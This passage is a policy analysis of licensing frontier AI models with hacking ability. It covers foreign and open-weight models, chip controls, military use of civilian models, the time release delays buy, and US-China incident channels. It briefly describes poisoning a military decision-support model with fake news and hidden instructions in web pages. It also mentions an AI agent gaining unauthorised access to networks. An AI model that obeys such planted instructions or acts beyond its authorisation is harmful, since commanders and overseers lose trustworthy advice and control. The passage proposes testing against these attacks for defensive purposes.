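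Forbidding open weights altogether would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* points out that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the most capable American hacking models, and that nobody can know who will be attacked next. Most other countries may have to build their defences on open models. A critic quoted by The Next Web replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He is probably right about hospitals, but it is less clear that withholding American weights would help them while Chinese ones remain available.

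### Foreign developers and states

A licensing agency has three main ways to act against a model from abroad. It can control sales, hosting or computing power.

The agency can require a foreign company to get a licence before it sells a model in the United States. This would give the company a commercial reason to cooperate, as the EU's rules do for foreign developers who want European customers. But someone who attacks an American command system is likely to be in another country, where the model stays on sale.

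The agency can forbid American websites from distributing an unlicensed model. This would deter ordinary businesses from using it, but an attacker could download the model from a foreign site or keep using a copy they already have.

**Computing power.** The government can make cloud companies check who rents their chips and report suspicious customers. This works best against someone training a frontier model, which takes an enormous number of chips for months. Someone who only wants to run a finished model needs far fewer, and can avoid the checks by renting chips abroad, using a stolen account or buying his own. Export controls can also leave gaps. The American rule of 16 November requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United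 States. A Chinese developer could look for chips in a country the rule does not cover.

Chip controls may still lengthen the lag by slowing the training of the next foreign model, and restrictions on the best American models might too. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is relatively weak at hacking. A model distilled from one that refuses hacking requests would learn little about hacking. If this plausible but unproven explanation is right, a licence that keeps those refusals in place would delay foreign competitors, as well as customers, in gaining hacking capabilities.

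States with large intelligence services are the most able to attack command systems, and they need commercial models less than other attackers do. They already have skilled staff, stolen passwords, people inside target organisations and a stock of software flaws unknown to the vendors. Stuxnet, the theft of American security-clearance records, the SolarWinds hack and the attack on Viasat's modems all took place before ChatGPT was released. These states can also train their own model, adapt an open one or steal the weights of a closed one.

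A new model could still help these states. A team that spends weeks looking for a way into one network might use the model to examine twenty in the same time. A licence keeps that help from them only until they find an equivalent model, and they are better placed than anyone else to find one early.

Supporters of licensing can argue, with some justification, that criminals and weaker states depend on commercial products. Criminals used Claude in the ransomware attacks that Anthropic reported in 2025, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models. Criminals mostly want money, and they would make little from attacking a missile-warning network. The danger is that they hit a military supplier by chance. A ransomware attack that shut down a satellite operator during a crisis could look like the first move of a war. Criminals don't usually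 need a frontier model for that, because most cyberattacks use known flaws that the victim hasn't patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

The reply is more convincing for a weaker state in a regional conflict. Suppose a country without much hacking expertise could use a new model to cut its neighbour's military satellite link. A licence might deny it this ability for half a year, which would be very valuable if a crisis happened in those months. A crisis can be over in less time than that, and the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 ended within days. But nobody can control when a crisis happens, and the country would have the ability in any crisis after the delay.

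### Civilian models inside armed forces

Trump's 5 June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), covers the government's own use of AI. It directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to give their staff frontier models "without delay" and gives them 120 days to change their purchasing rules so they can quickly adopt new models from several suppliers.

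The June order allows 30 days for testing, but the memorandum is meant to get the same model to intelligence analysts and military planners as soon as possible. The model's first users may therefore include the people whose mistakes could do the most damage.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that sells a general-purpose model to the public must still meet the Act's requirements for that model, but those requirements do not cover a decision-support system that an army builds from it.

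Suppose an agency licenses a model after testing its hacking ability and its use in disinformation campaigns. The public version refuses dangerous requests, and the developer monitors its users. A defence ministry then obtains a private copy. The ministry removes some of the refusals because its staff have to discuss targets and weapons. It runs the copy on a classified network that the developer can't see, connects it to intelligence reports, satellite images and foreign news, and uses it to rank a commander's options.

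Every condition the agency relied on has now changed. The agency also never tested whether the model gives sound advice when some of its sources are false, which is the most important question. An attacker could plant a fake news story for the model to summarise, or hide instructions to the model in a web page that no human analyst would read closely. Either way, the commander might see only a confidently worded sentence in a briefing. The memorandum orders an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons but does not require it to cover decision-support software.

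The memorandum does require testing. It gave the NSA director and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for evaluating AI in national security, and it required other officials to plan a test range. The resulting tests could suit military use better than any a civilian agency would run. But the organisation that wants the model would also judge it, while under pressure to adopt it quickly.

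A recall would also be difficult. The memorandum tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. This makes sense for the military, because a supplier shouldn't be able to switch off a system during a battle. It also means that a developer ordered by a licensing agency to withdraw a faulty model could withdraw the public version and leave the military copy running.

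A licensing law could close part of this gap without putting civilians in charge of military software. It could require a developer to tell the armed forces about every serious fault the auditors found, and to report later faults to its military customers on the same day it reports them to the agency. The military would test the finished decision-support system by planting fake information and hidden instructions in its inputs, and would tell the agency about any weakness that probably also affects the public version of the model.

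### How much time a delay buys

Let month 0 be the date on which a developer would have released a new closed model to everyone. The licence delays that release by D months, and an open-weight model with about the same hacking ability arrives after L months. Attackers who can't get the closed model any other way must wait for whichever comes first:

time bought = the smaller of D and L

Delaying a closed model's release by a month keeps its capabilities from attackers for that month, but a year's delay does so for only four to seven months. After that, attackers can use an equivalent open model while the public and most defenders are still waiting for the closed one, so the agency gains nothing by holding it back any longer.

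The table shows what defenders can finish in that time. The first row is an estimate, and the 90-day custom for fixing software flaws comes from The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. The other durations come from cases described earlier.

| Defence | Time needed | Done by month 4? | Done by month 7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach officials' staff a call-back procedure | Weeks | Yes | Yes |
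| Ship nearly 30,000 new satellite modems, as Viasat did | About 5 weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Write and release a fix for commercial software | Up to 90 days by custom | Yes, with a month to install it | Yes, with four months to install it |
| Test a patch fully on a weapon system | Months | Perhaps | Probably |
| Deliver a major new weapon system | More than 12 years on average | No | No |

The third row assumes that the supplier learns of the flaw on the first day. If government examiners use their 30 days first, and the supplier then finds the flaw immediately but takes the full 90 days to fix it, the fix comes out at about month 4. An open equivalent could arrive at the same time, so the supplier's customers would have no time to install the fix first. An agency could save those 30 days by giving suppliers the model at the same time as the examiners.

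The number of flaws is another limit. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing, and by late May they had used it to find more than 10,000 flaws, according to the blog post *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched*. If all of these were real, the partners would have to fix about 575 a week to finish in four months, or about 330 a week to finish in seven. They would do better to start with the products that armed forces and their suppliers use most.

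Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, the model built working exploits for 8 of them. Some months later, the open model GLM-5.3 worked from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Epoch AI reports that it built working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The experiments differed, so they don't show that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview.

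Defenders have much less time for some flaws than for others. If only the new model can find a flaw, the licence may give them the full four to seven months. Once someone publishes the fix, attackers with today's open models can start work the same day, and delaying the next closed model will not stop them. Suppliers therefore need to send fixes to users as soon as they publish them. This is easy for a browser that updates itself but much harder for systems in a hospital or an army.

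### Working with other countries

If foreign developers also delayed dangerous models, L would grow and each country's delay would achieve more. The most modest first step is for countries to accept each other's test results instead of repeating the tests. Britain and the United States are close to this already. Their institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. The institutes had no power to stop publication, but they gave defenders an early estimate of what the model could do.

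To recognise each other's test results, countries would have to agree on details that change those results, such as the number of attempts, the token limit and whether the safeguards are on. Recognition would be easiest for tests on commercial software, because no country would show a rival a copy of its command network, and a rival that was shown one would have little reason to believe the results.

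Countries could also share incident reports, so that a victim does not mistake a stray AI agent for a deliberate attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports how several American experts think a channel between the two countries could work. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks a likely trigger is an agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

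Chan's threshold would be too high for command systems. An agent that got into a warning network and damaged nothing might frighten the network's owner more than a hospital shutdown would. A better rule would require governments to report any known intrusion into a military network, even a harmless one, though each government would fear revealing how it had detected the intrusion. Neither government would use the channel to admit deliberate spying, so it would mainly help with accidents.

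The United States and China agreed to set up this kind of channel when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. They also announced a regular dialogue, which the United States calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term artificial intelligence. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost the same apart from the name. In both, the two countries promise to discuss risks and benefits, but neither text mentions licensing.

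In November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. This is the most useful agenda item for civilian licensing because Chinese companies publish the leading open-weight models. If those companies tested their models' hacking ability before publishing them, and warned software suppliers about what they found, defenders would gain time even if China never refused a release.

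Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave a more general account, saying that Xi had called for the countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Even as Bessent described it, the agreement covers how armed forces use AI and would not restrict a civilian model that someone uses to attack them.

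At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States and China were also still arguing about chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September summit's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. The leaders were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. A working incident channel and some exchange of test methods seem possible soon, but a joint power to stop a model's release does not.
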